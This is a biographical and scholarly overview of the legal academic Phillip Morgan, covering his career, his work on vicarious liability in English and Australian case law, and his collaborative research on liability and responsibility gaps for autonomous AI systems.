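# Phillip Morgan: from vicarious liability to the law of AI accidents

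## Education, legal practice and posts at York

Phillip Morgan is a legal academic, barrister and part-time judge who holds the Chair of Private Law at York Law School, at the University of York in England. He works mainly on tort law, which lets victims of civil wrongs sue for compensation. He became known for his articles on vicarious liability, the rule that makes one party pay for another's tort. Since about 2019 he has worked with York's safety engineers and philosophers on AI and autonomous systems, and he has edited two books on AI and private law.

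A road accident shows why a tort lawyer might take an interest in AI. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver and, because of vicarious liability, the company that employs the driver. If the company replaces the driver with software, the cyclist may suffer the same injury, but there is no careless driver for the company to be vicariously liable for. Interviewed for the University of York's *Meet Dr Phillip Morgan* (2024), Morgan said that replacing human agents with AI systems has "fascinating consequences for private law, particularly tort". He thinks lawyers have yet to work out what those consequences are, or whether the law should adjust to them.

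### Torts, products and legal persons

The word "tort" comes from the French for "wrong". A textbook chapter, *General Introduction*, defines tort law as the law of civil liability for wrongfully inflicted injury, or at least a very large part of it, since breach of contract and breach of trust are also civil wrongs. The victim, rather than a public prosecutor, brings a civil case and usually asks for money. The person who commits a tort is called the tortfeasor.

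Most accident claims are in negligence. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable person would have in the same position, and that this failure caused the damage. If the defendant took reasonable care, the victim has no claim in negligence, however bad the injury.

Product liability, by contrast, is strict, meaning that it applies whether or not anyone was careless. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product, and in some cases its supplier, must compensate people injured by the defect. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which can be hard with a complicated product.

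Only a legal person can owe a duty or commit a tort. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties and to answer for them in court, and companies have it as well as human beings, but AI systems do not. How an organisation is divided into legal persons can affect whether the people it harms are compensated. In *Judgment-Proofing Voluntary Sector Organisations from Liability in Tort*, Morgan (2020) explains how a charity could put its risky activities into one entity and its assets into another, so that anyone who sues the first entity finds it has no money to pay them. He thinks this should mostly work under ordinary English law, although courts or legislatures might intervene, and the charity might damage its reputation and lose volunteers.

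Morgan's article *Vicarious Liability for Group Companies* (2015) argues that one legal person may employ another, such as a company, for the purposes of vicarious liability, or have a relationship with it that is "akin to employment", meaning close enough to employment to trigger the liability without an employment contract. If that is right, someone can be vicariously liable for a tortfeasor that is not human. The tortfeasor must still be a legal person, which an AI system is not.

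### The two questions of vicarious liability

When a worker injures someone, the victim may have three ways to hold the organisation behind the worker liable, and Morgan (2012), in *Recasting Vicarious Liability*, insists on keeping them separate. The organisation may have broken a duty of its own by choosing, training or monitoring the worker badly. It may owe the victim a non-delegable duty, as people who look after other people's goods do. It can then hand the task to someone else but stays liable if that person does it wrongly, however carefully it chose them. Or it may be vicariously liable for the worker's tort, even if it broke no duty of its own.

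The distinction matters because sometimes only one of these claims will succeed. An employer that selected, trained and supervised its worker properly, and that owes the victim no non-delegable duty, can be held liable only vicariously. Vicarious liability gives the victim a second defendant, usually one with money or insurance. The victim may sue the worker, the employer or both, but recovers compensation only once. This also helps the worker, because a victim whom the employer has paid has no need to pursue the worker's savings.

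Judges and scholars have never agreed on why an employer that did nothing wrong should pay. One common answer is loss distribution, which Sasse (2018), in *Vicarious Liability*, a review for fellow practitioners, describes as the widely held view that the cost should fall on whoever can better bear it and insure against it. The legal scholar Robert Stevens objects that this cannot explain why a householder with no insurance may be liable for domestic staff. Nor can it explain why liability stops at the employer, when the state could spread the loss much further. The main rival is enterprise liability, the theory that whoever takes the profits of an enterprise should also take its losses. This does not easily explain why charities and public bodies, which make no profit, may still be vicariously liable. Douglas Brodie, who defends the theory, answers that charities too create risks in pursuit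 of their own aims. Jenny Steele describes a moral version, on which it would be unfair for one individual to carry the whole risk of a service the community needs, such as policing. Morgan is unpersuaded, and asks why, if the point is to share the cost of policing, liability stops with the chief constable and not with the nation.

Courts have had to decide cases without settling that argument. They ask whether the relationship between the defendant and the tortfeasor is of the right kind, and whether the tort is closely enough connected with that relationship.

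Employment is the standard example of a relationship that can give rise to vicarious liability. Hiring an independent contractor, such as a self-employed plumber who mends a pipe, normally does not create such a relationship. Relationships akin to employment lie between the two. In 2012, for example, the UK Supreme Court held a Catholic institute vicariously liable for abuse by teachers who were its members but not its employees.

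Even when the wrongdoer is an employee, the employer is not always liable. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist on the round, the employer is liable, but usually not if the driver had borrowed the van for a private weekend trip. The leading test comes from the decision of the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, in *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), as developed in a later case. A court asks whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employer had authorised that it is fair to treat it as part of the job. In *Lister*, the warden of a school boarding house abused the boys in his care. His employers were liable because they had given him the task of looking after the boys, even though abuse was the opposite of what they wanted.

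The questions of whose acts count and which acts count are easy to confuse. In *Maga*, a Court of Appeal case about a priest who abused a boy with no ties to the Church, the court treated the priest as an employee for the purposes of the appeal. Morgan points out that the decision therefore offers guidance only on which acts count. Hailsham Chambers' *Vicarious Liability*, a paper by barristers, criticises the courts for developing the two-stage test in an "increasingly unprincipled manner", and says recent cases have stretched the outer limits of both stages.

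Neither question arises at all until somebody has committed a tort.

### Education and practice at the Bar

Morgan read law at Girton College, Cambridge, where he took a starred First and came top in Part IB of the Law Tripos, the Cambridge law degree. He then took the Bachelor of Civil Law (BCL), a postgraduate degree, at Christ Church, Oxford, and passed with distinction. He trained for the Bar at the College of Law, where he was graded Outstanding. In 2007 he became a barrister through the Middle Temple, one of the four Inns of Court that admit barristers in England and Wales. By his own count, he won eighteen scholarships and prizes during this period.

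He also holds a doctorate from University College London, but his staff profile, the University of York's *Professor Phillip Morgan*, gives neither its subject nor its date. A notice for a lunchtime talk, the University of Oxford's *Volunteers and the Law of Negligence* (2015), calls him "Mr Phillip Morgan" in June 2015, which suggests that he received the doctorate later. York was calling him "Dr" by the time of his first judicial appointments in January 2023. An older staff page, the University of York's *Dr Phillip Morgan*, describes a historical and comparative study of charitable immunity, the doctrine that once shielded charities from tort claims in parts of the common law world. This could plausibly have been his thesis, but the page does not link it to the degree.

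Morgan served his pupillage, the apprenticeship for new barristers, at Essex Court Chambers, a group of self-employed commercial barristers who share premises and staff. He worked mainly on large shipping, international trade and civil fraud cases in the Commercial Court and before arbitrators. He then moved to Crown Office Chambers, whose work in insurance, personal injury, clinical negligence and construction was much closer to the accident law of his later articles. He regularly conducted trials and applications in the county courts, which hear most ordinary civil claims, and also appeared in the High Court, the Companies Court and the coroner's court.

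Morgan was judicial assistant to Lord Judge, the Lord Chief Justice, and to Lord Carnwath, then Senior President of Tribunals and later a Justice of the Supreme Court. Judicial assistants help senior judges with legal research and preparing cases. The profile gives no dates, but his post with Lord Judge cannot have begun before October 2008, when Lord Judge became Lord Chief Justice. Before York, Morgan also taught law at Southampton and at Girton, his old college.

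Nearly all of this early history rests on what Morgan himself has written, though none of it is implausible. The profile and the older staff page, which share most of their wording, are the only sources for the examination results, the prizes, the two sets of chambers, the judicial assistant posts and the teaching at Southampton and Girton. Alibris' *Phillip Morgan*, a bookseller's reproduction of an author's note, also mentions the three universities and the Middle Temple, but it is not independent confirmation because authors usually supply such notes.

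### From Lecturer to Professor

Morgan's career at York is easier to date because his publications and university announcements give his rank. *Recasting Vicarious Liability*, published in November 2012, lists him as Lecturer, and the 2020 article on judgment-proofing lists him as Senior Lecturer. The announcement of his tribunal appointments, which took effect in January 2023, lists him as Reader in Law, a rank that York equates with associate professor, so he was promoted to Reader between 2020 and the start of 2023.

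Morgan became a full professor between 18 July 2024, when the University of York published its interview with "Dr" Morgan, and 3 September 2025, when the Law School called him Professor of Private Law. York Law School's *2025 news* (2025) does not announce the promotion. The older staff page still listed him as a Reader in January 2026, but it also omits the tribunal posts of January 2023, so its text has probably not been revised since before then.

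Morgan has been a visiting fellow at Magdalen College, Oxford, a visiting associate professor at the University of Hong Kong, and a visiting researcher at Trinity College Dublin and at Georgetown in Washington. The first two posts seem to have been the more substantial. He edits book reviews and review articles for the *Journal of Professional Negligence* and is an editor of the *Professional Negligence and Liability Reports*. He sits on the council of the Society of Legal Scholars and formerly convened its torts section. His York pages are again the only source for the editorial and society posts and for the exact titles of the visiting ones.

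The theses Morgan lists for his doctoral students cover liability in the gig economy, where the line between employee and contractor is disputed, and efficient breach in commercial contracts. Several others concern AI: its use in open banking, potentially defamatory news stories written by software, and technology that persuades people to enter contracts. He also leads the legal training in SAINTS, York's doctoral centre for safe AI.

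### Judicial posts

Morgan won his first two judgeships in open competitions run by the Judicial Appointments Commission. Both are "fee-paid" posts, meaning that they are part-time and allow a judge to keep another job. The Lord Chancellor, Dominic Raab, appointed him to the Employment Tribunals in the North East region, which hear claims about unfair dismissal, redundancy, unpaid wages, discrimination and the mistreatment of whistleblowers. Sir Keith Lindblom, the Senior President of Tribunals, appointed him to the Social Entitlement Chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals over social security, child support, asylum support and compensation for criminal injuries.

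His employment tribunal post is somewhat relevant to his research. Only employees can claim for unfair dismissal, so these tribunals often have to decide whether a worker is an employee. Vicarious liability raises a similar question about the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer, though the legal tests differ.

In September 2025 Morgan gained a third post, this time in the ordinary courts. The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, appointed him a Deputy District Judge on the North Eastern Circuit, to hear civil and family cases (York Law School, 2025). The New Law Journal's *Simpson Millar lawyer appointed as deputy district judge* (2022), a notice about a different appointee, describes the job as two or three days a month, or around thirty sittings a year, in the county courts and the local registries of the High Court. When he joined the tribunals, Morgan noted that academics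 seldom hold judicial posts and said he hoped other legal academics would apply.

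## Work on vicarious liability, 2011 to 2019

Morgan's articles from this period are mostly about people who do an organisation's work without being its employees, such as priests, volunteers and foster carers. He wanted courts to ask how much control the organisation had over these people, rather than whether they had an employment contract. English courts have since moved partway towards this approach, but Australia's highest court has refused to.

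### The priest cases

In *Maga*, the case of the priest who abused a boy with no ties to the Church, the Court of Appeal reasoned partly from the priest's status. On this reasoning, an organisation is vicariously liable for an employee's tort if it raised the employee's standing and so made the tort materially more likely. Morgan criticised this in the *Modern Law Review* in 2011. He later argued that if courts also used it to decide whose acts an organisation can be liable for, the Crown might have to answer for a newly made peer who used the title to defraud people.

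The next priest case was *JGE*, also known as *E v English Province of Our Lady of Charity and another* (2012). According to the Court of Appeal's judgment, the claimant went to live in a children's home run by nuns in 1970, when she was six. She alleged that a priest, Father Baldwin, repeatedly raped her there and at the church. The trustees of the Portsmouth diocese replied that a priest holds an office and is nobody's employee. Earlier abuse claims against the Church had depended on whether the abuse fell within the priest's role. This was apparently one of the first two cases in which the Church disputed that its relationship with a priest could make it vicariously liable at all.

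In November 2011 Mr Justice MacDuff held in the High Court, in the claimant's favour, that the relationship between bishop and priest was close enough for vicarious liability. In *Revising Vicarious Liability*, Morgan warned commercial lawyers to take notice, since commercial claims had soon followed earlier abuse cases. He also thought the judge's test far too broad. Few relationships are closer than that of parent and child, yet English law does not make parents vicariously liable for their children.

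The Court of Appeal upheld the result by a majority in July 2012, but it declined to endorse the test and held instead that the relationship was akin to employment. According to Morgan, Lord Justice Ward cites *Revising Vicarious Liability* at paragraph 56 and takes up the point about parents at paragraph 61. Lord Justice Davis cites Morgan at paragraph 117 and seems to accept his criticisms of the status argument shortly afterwards. *Recasting Vicarious Liability*, Morgan's best-known article on the subject, came out four months after the judgment, too late to be cited.

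A year later, in *Allen v Chief Constable of Hampshire*, Lord Justice Gross approved a note by Morgan in the *Law Quarterly Review*, according to a footnote in *Vicarious Liability for Group Companies*. Morgan's University of York profile says that the High Court of Australia, the Supreme Court of Ireland and the High Court in Malaysia have cited him with approval, and that counsel have used his work in argument before the UK Supreme Court, but it doesn't name the cases. Jonathan Morgan of Cambridge also writes on vicarious liability, so a citation to "Morgan" in this area may be to him.

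### The problem of volunteers

*Recasting Vicarious Liability* starts from the "Big Society", the Cameron government's plan for voluntary groups to take over services from paid public employees. In a 2010–11 government survey, 39% of adults said they had volunteered through an organisation at least once in the past year. Charities were also competing with companies for commercial contracts, and sometimes sent volunteers to do the work.

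The law divided workers into employees and independent contractors, and an unpaid volunteer is not really either. Courts had dealt with other awkward cases one at a time, holding a master of hounds liable for trespassing riders, school governors for a pupil who was steering the school's rowing boat, and a nightclub for doormen whom a security firm employed. Morgan thinks these decisions show that judges disliked the two-way division but were not willing to say so.

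Morgan argues that vicarious liability needs no contract. The legal scholar J. W. Neyers had argued that it does, because an employer implicitly promises to cover its employees for liabilities they incur at work, and the victim takes over the benefit of this promise. Morgan replies that no employer would promise to cover an employee for abusing children, and that no court would enforce the promise if one did. Yet the employers in *Lister*, the boarding-house case, were liable for such abuse. Neyers can only say that such cases are wrongly decided or concern the employer's own fault. His theory also has difficulty explaining why the Ministry of Defence regularly pays for torts committed by members of the armed forces, who have no contract with the Crown.

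Morgan also adds to the usual objections to loss distribution and enterprise liability. If the aim is to spread losses, Morgan argues, a tax-funded compensation scheme would do it better. Vicarious liability adds only one or two defendants, who then spread the loss by raising their prices. Enterprise liability does not explain why an organisation is not liable for independent contractors, unless each contractor is running a separate enterprise, which is often doubtful. Morgan does not think that combining several bad justifications produces a good one.

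Morgan prefers Robert Stevens's idea of asking whose team the wrongdoer was playing for. A goal counts whether a professional or an unpaid teammate scores it. This explains why volunteers should be treated like employees, but it is less clear why the team should pay when it did nothing wrong. Three years later, in *Vicarious Liability for Group Companies*, Morgan offered more of an answer, arguing that if you give someone a job to do for your purposes and have the power to control how they do it, there is a moral case for holding you liable for their wrongs, even if you never use that power.

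### Control and discretion

Morgan's own test applies only if one party has given the other a task that benefits the first party or serves its objectives. This is why parents are not generally liable for their children. Telling a child to do their homework serves the parent's hopes for the child, which does not satisfy the test.

If there is such a task, Morgan places the relationship on a chart with two axes, day-to-day control and discretion in role. Day-to-day control covers hours, place, uniform, discipline, lunch breaks and everything else except the method of work. Discretion in role is how far the person can choose that method. The more discretion people have, the more day-to-day control the organisation must have over them before it is liable.

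Suppose a charity such as St John Ambulance contracts to provide first aid at a concert and sends two first-aiders with the same training and uniform, one paid and one a volunteer. Each treats a suspected heart attack with Reiki, a form of healing by touch, and leaves the patient worse off. The charity selected, trained and supervised both properly, so it has broken no duty of its own. The paid first-aider's patient can still sue the charity, because it is vicariously liable for its employee. If liability depends on a contract of employment, the volunteer's patient can sue only the volunteer, who may have no insurance and could lose their savings.

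Under Morgan's test, the charity has given both of them a task that serves its purposes. It tells them where to stand, when to be on duty and what to wear, and it can send either of them home. Perhaps it has slightly less control over the volunteer, who can turn down a shift without losing any wages. But both must follow set procedures and neither may use Reiki, so they have little discretion, and moderate day-to-day control is enough for the relationship to qualify in both cases. A court would still have to ask whether the tort was closely enough connected with the role. It clearly was, because the charity sent them to the concert to treat patients, so both patients can sue the charity.

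By contrast, a church would probably not be liable for a volunteer who cleans its hall after hours, using whatever methods and equipment they like. The church has little control over them beyond the power to keep them out of the building.

Morgan thinks the objection that made control unfashionable as a test, that managers cannot tell skilled workers such as surgeons how to do their work, confuses skill with authority. A hospital can lay down the procedures its surgeons must follow, just as a shipping company can tell its captains how to navigate, whether or not the managers could do the job themselves. The company cannot give such orders to a harbour pilot, who is more like an independent contractor. Morgan makes a similar point about priests. A bishop cannot expel a priest from the priesthood, just as a hospital cannot strike a doctor off the medical register, though the hospital can still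 dismiss the doctor.

The chart has no units, and Morgan says it is "not an exact science". Two judges could agree on every fact about a relationship and still disagree about which side of the line it falls on. Morgan accepts that this problem will be worst near the boundary, as it already was under existing law. He also accepts that his test would extend liability somewhat. Some franchisors might be liable for their franchisees, and some universities for science PhD students who work fixed hours on a supervisor's project.

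### Companies, foster carers and footballers

*Vicarious Liability for Group Companies* extends the argument from people to companies. A business that handles asbestos, for example, can put the dangerous work into a subsidiary and keep the assets in the parent company. The subsidiary pays the parent rent, licence fees and dividends, so little is left when injured people sue. In *Adams v Cape* the Court of Appeal held that a group may do this even if the purpose is to protect the parent from future tort claims. Sometimes the parent owes the victims a duty of its own, as the court held in another asbestos case, *Chandler v Cape* (2012). But a parent that only holds shares can usually avoid such a duty.

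Morgan proposes asking whether the subsidiary is akin to an employee of the parent. The parent's power to appoint directors would not count, because it is an ordinary feature of company law, but control through contracts or in practice would. His main reason is that this approach respects the subsidiary's separate legal personality. The law already makes one person liable for another in some circumstances, and he would treat the subsidiary like any other person. He leaves aside his objections to loss distribution and enterprise liability, and argues only that if the Supreme Court believes in those theories, it should accept the result. He admits that a parent that stays well out of its subsidiary's operations could still escape liability.

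Morgan (2016) returned to abuse cases in *Fostering, Vicarious Liability, Non-Delegable Duties, and Intentional Torts*, which commented on a claim against Nottinghamshire County Council by a woman whose foster carers had abused her when she was a child. In 2012 he had already pointed out that the regulation of fostering had changed significantly since a court refused, in the 1980s, to treat foster parents as a council's agents. He had also warned against inventing non-delegable duties to fill gaps in vicarious liability. Such duties require no close connection between the tort and the role, so an organisation could be more exposed to liability for volunteers and other non-employees than for its own staff. In 2017 the Supreme Court decided the fostering case, *Armes*, and rejected a non-delegable duty but held the council vicariously liable.

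Morgan (2016), in *Certainty in Vicarious Liability*, discussed two Supreme Court decisions of that year. In *Cox*, a prisoner working in a prison kitchen negligently injured the catering manager, and the Ministry of Justice was liable. In *Mohamud*, a petrol station attendant attacked a customer who had asked to print some documents, and the supermarket that employed him was liable. Courts had traditionally required a job to provide more than a "mere opportunity" to commit the tort. Morgan thought *Mohamud* left little of that rule. Goudkamp and Plunkett (2017), in *Vicarious liability in Australia*, quote him on this and go further, saying that the decision essentially emasculated the rule.

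By 2018 Morgan was worried that liability was spreading too far. *Vicarious Liability and the Beautiful Game* (Morgan, 2018) argues that the expanded doctrine now reaches amateur as well as professional football, and may cover violence on and off the pitch. The Football Association's insurance scheme for the grassroots game had not kept up with this expansion. Many small clubs are unincorporated associations, which have no legal personality, so a successful claimant might be able to take the members' own assets. The courts had developed this type of liability for highly organised religious orders, and Morgan wanted them to narrow it for village teams, perhaps by requiring a stronger connection between the tort and the player's role.

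His article on judgment-proofing, in press in 2019, is about charities that shield their assets from claims. A charity that is vicariously liable for its volunteers has more reason to shield its assets as the asbestos companies did, and *Adams v Cape* suggests that a court might allow this.

### What the UK Supreme Court did

In November 2012, the same month that *Recasting Vicarious Liability* appeared, the Supreme Court adopted the "akin to employment" category in the case of the Catholic teaching brothers and confirmed that no contract of employment was necessary, one of Morgan's central claims. *Cox* went further, since prisoners are not employees and a prison is not a commercial business. Lord Reed's test, which Goudkamp and Plunkett quote, is whether the wrongdoer's activities were an integral part of the defendant's business and for its benefit, and whether the defendant created the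 risk by assigning those activities. He did not limit "business" to commercial business. The test is quite close to Morgan's requirement of an assigned task, and a uniformed first-aider would probably satisfy it, paid or unpaid.

But the court reached this result by reasoning Morgan had advised against. As *Vicarious Liability for Group Companies* acknowledges, Lord Phillips relied on insurance, deep pockets and enterprise risk in the case of the brothers. He also preferred to consider how far the wrongdoer was integrated into the organisation, whereas Morgan had emphasised control. Morgan had supported that emphasis with the Court of Appeal's earlier decision that the brothers' institute was not liable because the school's managers controlled the teaching. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Morgan's chart could perhaps accommodate the new result, because the institute had a great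 deal of day-to-day control over the brothers' lives even though it did not direct their lessons.

The expansion stopped in 2020 with two decisions, *Barclays* and *Morrison*. An article published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2022) called them "a slam on the brakes". In *Barclays*, the bank was not liable for assaults that a self-employed doctor allegedly committed during medical examinations he carried out for it. Earlier judgments had listed features that make a relationship resemble employment. Hailsham Chambers (2020) explain that Lady Hale held that these can help in doubtful cases, but serve no purpose when someone is plainly running an independent business.

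I doubt that Morgan's test would have changed the result, because a doctor has a lot of discretion over how to conduct an examination and the bank had little day-to-day control.

The reasoning still moved away from Morgan's position. He had wanted to replace the division between employees and independent contractors, but *Barclays* restored it as the starting point of the inquiry. The Oxford article argues that courts should apply that division more consistently, and suggests they might recognise non-delegable duties more often, the remedy Morgan had warned against.

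*Morrison* was closer to Morgan's views. The court held that a supermarket was not vicariously liable when an employee with a grudge published his colleagues' payroll data online. This partly restored the limit that Morgan thought *Mohamud* had removed.

*BXB* (2023) concerned an elder of the Jehovah's Witnesses who raped a member of his congregation. The Court of Appeal found a close connection because the organisation had conferred authority on its elders and they had the opportunity for physical proximity to the congregation (quoted by Giliker in *Vicarious liability in the UK Supreme Court and High Court of Australia*). This reasoning resembles the status argument Morgan had attacked in *Maga*. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because the elder was not carrying out his role when he committed the rape. It accepted, however, that the relationship was akin to employment, although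 elders are unpaid. English law is now fairly close to Morgan's position on volunteers and status, but it has not adopted his two axes. Brown (2021), in *Developing a Contextual Pluralist Model of Vicarious Liability*, finds that the doctrine still has no unifying rationale.

### Australia's refusal

The facts of *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024) were close to those of *JGE*. According to the High Court of Australia's judgment, an assistant priest in Victoria sexually abused a five-year-old boy twice in 1971 while visiting the family home. The trial judge found that the Church's internal law gave the bishop at least as much control over the priest as an employer would have. He held the diocese vicariously liable and awarded $230,000, and Victoria's Court of Appeal agreed.

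The High Court overturned both decisions in November 2024. In a joint judgment, five of the seven judges said that only employment can give rise to vicarious liability, and refused to extend it to relationships akin to employment. They also thought it wrong to argue from control, because control suggests fault or risk, and vicarious liability is concerned with neither. This rejects the central idea of Morgan's theory. Both he and the judges complain that nobody has found a satisfactory rationale for the doctrine. This led him to build a single test that covers everyone, while the judges were unwilling to expand the doctrine for the same reason. Justice Gleeson would have accepted the wider category, according to the law firm HWL Ebsworth's *Vicarious liability in Australia*.

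In Australia, a volunteer's tort cannot trigger vicarious liability, according to Crown Law's *Bird v DP (A Pseudonym) [2024] HCA 41*, a briefing by the Queensland government's lawyers. The paid first-aider's patient could sue the charity, but the volunteer's patient could not, unless the charity had breached its own duty or a statute made it liable. South Australia, for example, has legislation on volunteers.

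Australia is now unusual in not extending vicarious liability to relationships akin to employment. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (2025) lists England and Wales, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and Singapore as places that accept such relationships. Giliker (2025), in *Caging the Bird*, calls the result a "radical split". Part of the explanation may be political. Goudkamp and Plunkett, writing about an earlier Australian case, point out that every Australian jurisdiction passed statutes cutting back tort claims in the early 2000s, after an insurance crisis, and think this made judges more cautious.

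*Bird* may also lead victims to rely on the non-delegable duties that Morgan distrusted. Mohseni and Gomes (2025), in *Vicarious Liability and the Triumph of Form in Bird*, see the decision as part of a project to move the liability of enterprises into the law of non-delegable duties. They think that law has insecure foundations and should not cover intentional torts such as sexual abuse. They want legislation to reverse *Bird* instead.

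## Research on autonomous systems with York's engineers and philosophers, from 2019

Until 2019 the tortfeasors in Morgan's articles were people or companies. That year he published his first paper on machines that take over a person's work, with three engineers, a doctor and a philosopher. In the 2024 University of York interview where he explained his interest in such replacements, he also said that lawyers should not join AI projects "simply as obstacles to progress" or to check compliance, and should help to shape the technology. (Phil Morgan, a psychologist at Cardiff who studies autonomous vehicles, is a different person.)

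### Three gaps

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) asks why it is so hard to show that an autonomous system is safe, and who is responsible for the harm if it is not. Simon Burton worked for Bosch, the engineering company. Ibrahim Habli and John McDermid are computer scientists at York who specialise in safety, Tom Lawton is a doctor in Bradford, and Zoe Porter was then in York's philosophy department. Morgan was the only lawyer, so the legal argument is probably largely his, but all six put their names to the whole paper and are listed alphabetically.

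One of their two cases is AI Clinician, a system that advises doctors on treating sepsis in intensive care. About a fifth of these patients die within 90 days. Doctors can raise a patient's blood pressure with fluids or with drugs called vasopressors, but disagree about the right balance. AI Clinician uses 48 variables to place the patient in one of 750 states, then recommends a dose range for each treatment. It generally recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than the patients in its data received.

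The designers want the patient to recover, but they have to express this as moves towards states with higher scores. The system ignores the patient's history and uses only what staff have entered in the electronic record. A doctor at the bedside might see that a patient is already overloaded with fluid when the record doesn't show it. Burton and colleagues call the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify the "semantic gap". Testing does not easily close this gap, because following the system's advice could harm patients. The developers instead compared the advice with doctors' past decisions, assuming, unrealistically, that doctors also ignore a patient's history.

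Suppose AI Clinician recommends more fluid for a patient who already has too much, the doctor agrees, and the patient dies. According to a tradition going back to Aristotle, people deserve blame only if they had control over what they did and understood its likely consequences, or had no excuse for not understanding them. The designers did not choose this advice and may have been unable to foresee it. The doctor made the final decision, but busy doctors can come to rely on a system whose reasoning even experts struggle to explain. If nobody had enough control and knowledge to deserve the blame, there is a responsibility gap. The gap is narrower here than with a driverless car, because the doctor can refuse the advice.

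Burton and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap at the design stage through reflective equilibrium, a method they take mainly from the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, and revise either until the two fit. A team that understood both sepsis and the software could use this method to decide, for instance, when a doctor's reliance on the system becomes unacceptable. The designers would then have more control over what they were building, and could more fairly take the blame for it. The method does not deal with harm arising from events after the design stage.

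Compensation is a separate problem. If a competent doctor would have noticed that the patient was waterlogged, the doctor was negligent and the hospital is vicariously liable. If it was reasonable to rely on the system, the doctor was not negligent. A human colleague who gave the same advice might have been negligent, but AI Clinician cannot commit a tort, so the family loses a claim it might have had. This loss is called the liability gap. The hospital could still be negligent in choosing or maintaining the system, but probably not if it followed the manufacturer's guidance.

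The family could also sue the manufacturer, but Burton and colleagues doubt that this makes up for the lost claim. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover software unless it comes in a physical medium. The manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after the product left its hands, which matters for systems that keep learning. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The semantic gap also makes a negligence claim harder, because a manufacturer may not have been careless in failing to prevent behaviour that no one could have specified or foreseen.

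As a result, an organisation can reduce its liability by replacing employees with machines, even if the machines are more dangerous. Burton and colleagues think tort law should be "tech neutral", neither favouring nor penalising a new technology that carries the same risk as what it replaces. Morgan later calls this principle tech-impartiality. They propose a statute that would treat an autonomous system as a person only to make its user vicariously liable. Full legal personality would go too far, because the system could then own property and sue people. For automated vehicles, the AEV Act already gives victims a claim against the insurer, but Burton and colleagues call this an ad hoc solution that leaves the gap open for other systems.

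The argument is strongest where software takes over an employee's job. It is weaker where the software replaces an older machine, because victims had no vicarious claim for harm caused by the old machine either. A court would also need some way to decide whether software had been negligent, and the paper doesn't provide one. Morgan develops the proposal in his own later work.

### Robots and accountability

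White Rose Research Online, York's repository, lists one joint AI publication by Morgan for 2020, a research report with Youcef Gheraibia, Bob Kao, Rob Alexander and one other on the laws, standards and best practices for checking robots that inspect infrastructure. An older University of York profile of Morgan mentions a European Research Council project on liability and regulation for AI, under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. The profile doesn't name the project, and nothing connects the project to the robot report.

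The group returned to responsibility in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies* (Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2022), a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The co-authors included Habli, Lawton, McDermid, Morgan and Annette Zimmermann, a philosopher at Wisconsin-Madison. They point out that calls for "accountability" can mean either that somebody should explain what happened or that somebody should face the consequences. These may be different people. For example, after an accident an employee may have to give evidence in court, while only the employer owed the victim the relevant duty.

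They also distinguish kinds of explanation. Suppose an AI system recommends insulin. Someone can describe the recommendation, or explain that the insulin lowered the patient's glucose. Neither shows why insulin was the right treatment. The reason might be that simpler treatments had failed. Techniques for making AI explainable can help with description and, up to a point, with causes, but people have to explain why a decision was right.

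The legal point is close to Morgan's earlier work. Moral blame depends mainly on a person's reasons, but a vicariously liable employer has to pay however good its reasons were. Porter and colleagues worry that if policymakers concentrate on explanation, organisations could be very open about how a system works and still escape the consequences when it harms someone.

### A collision at sea

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) is the group's most detailed treatment of the subject. It began as a preprint and came out in the *Journal of Responsible Technology* in 2025, by which time Porter had moved to the computer science department. Morgan and his Law School colleague Joanna Al-Qaddoumi both worked on the paper, which builds on a notation developed by Philippa Ryan, another computer scientist there. Ryan also led *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues,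 2023), on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI. Al-Qaddoumi worked on this paper too, but Morgan did not.

The paper breaks down the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be an AI system, a human or an institution, and the occurrence can be a decision, action, omission or consequence. An asterisk marks the decisions, actions and omissions of machines to distinguish them from human ones. Diagrams join actors to occurrences with lines, each labelled with the sense in which the actor is responsible. The four main senses are adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

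To show how this works, Porter and colleagues invent an accident. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship by remote control and sees that it will hit a crewed vessel. Before the operator can change course, the connection drops and the ship switches to autonomous mode. Its cameras are covered in salt because nobody has maintained them properly, and its software fails to identify the other vessel in time. The ships collide and several of the crew die.

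| Sense of responsibility | What it means | Can an AI system have it? | Example from the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being one of the causes | Yes | The collision-avoidance system, which did not identify the vessel |
| Role | Having a task, a moral duty or a legal duty | Tasks only | The ship's owner, who should have had the cameras maintained |
| Legal liability | Being open to punishment or an order to pay compensation | No | The ship's manufacturer, which loses a product liability claim |
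| Moral | Having acted freely and with enough knowledge, and perhaps deserving blame | No | The owner, who could have foreseen that dirty cameras made a collision likelier |

The analysis begins with causes. Something counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The salt alone would not have sunk anyone, but it was enough when combined with the lost connection and the software's limits. The diagram does not rank the causes, and being a cause is not enough to make anyone liable or blameworthy.

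The next diagram adds roles. The authors assume that six actors had legal duties to prevent parts of the accident: the communications provider, the remote operator, the ship's owner, its manufacturer, the maker of the sensors and the company that developed the collision-avoidance system. They also say that a fair role should be clear, suited to the context and achievable, and should not conflict with the person's other duties. An engineer, for example, should not have to meet a deadline that would make the product unsafe.

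A lawyer for the families would then ask who had broken a duty and whether this caused the deaths. Tracing the software's failure to a particular company may be extremely complicated, so the lawyer might prefer to sue over the cameras. In the example, the claim succeeds against the manufacturer of the whole ship. Prosecutions could also follow for manslaughter or shipping offences, including one that requires no guilty state of mind but allows a defence of taking all reasonable precautions. Morgan trained in chambers that handled large shipping cases, so some of this may be his contribution.

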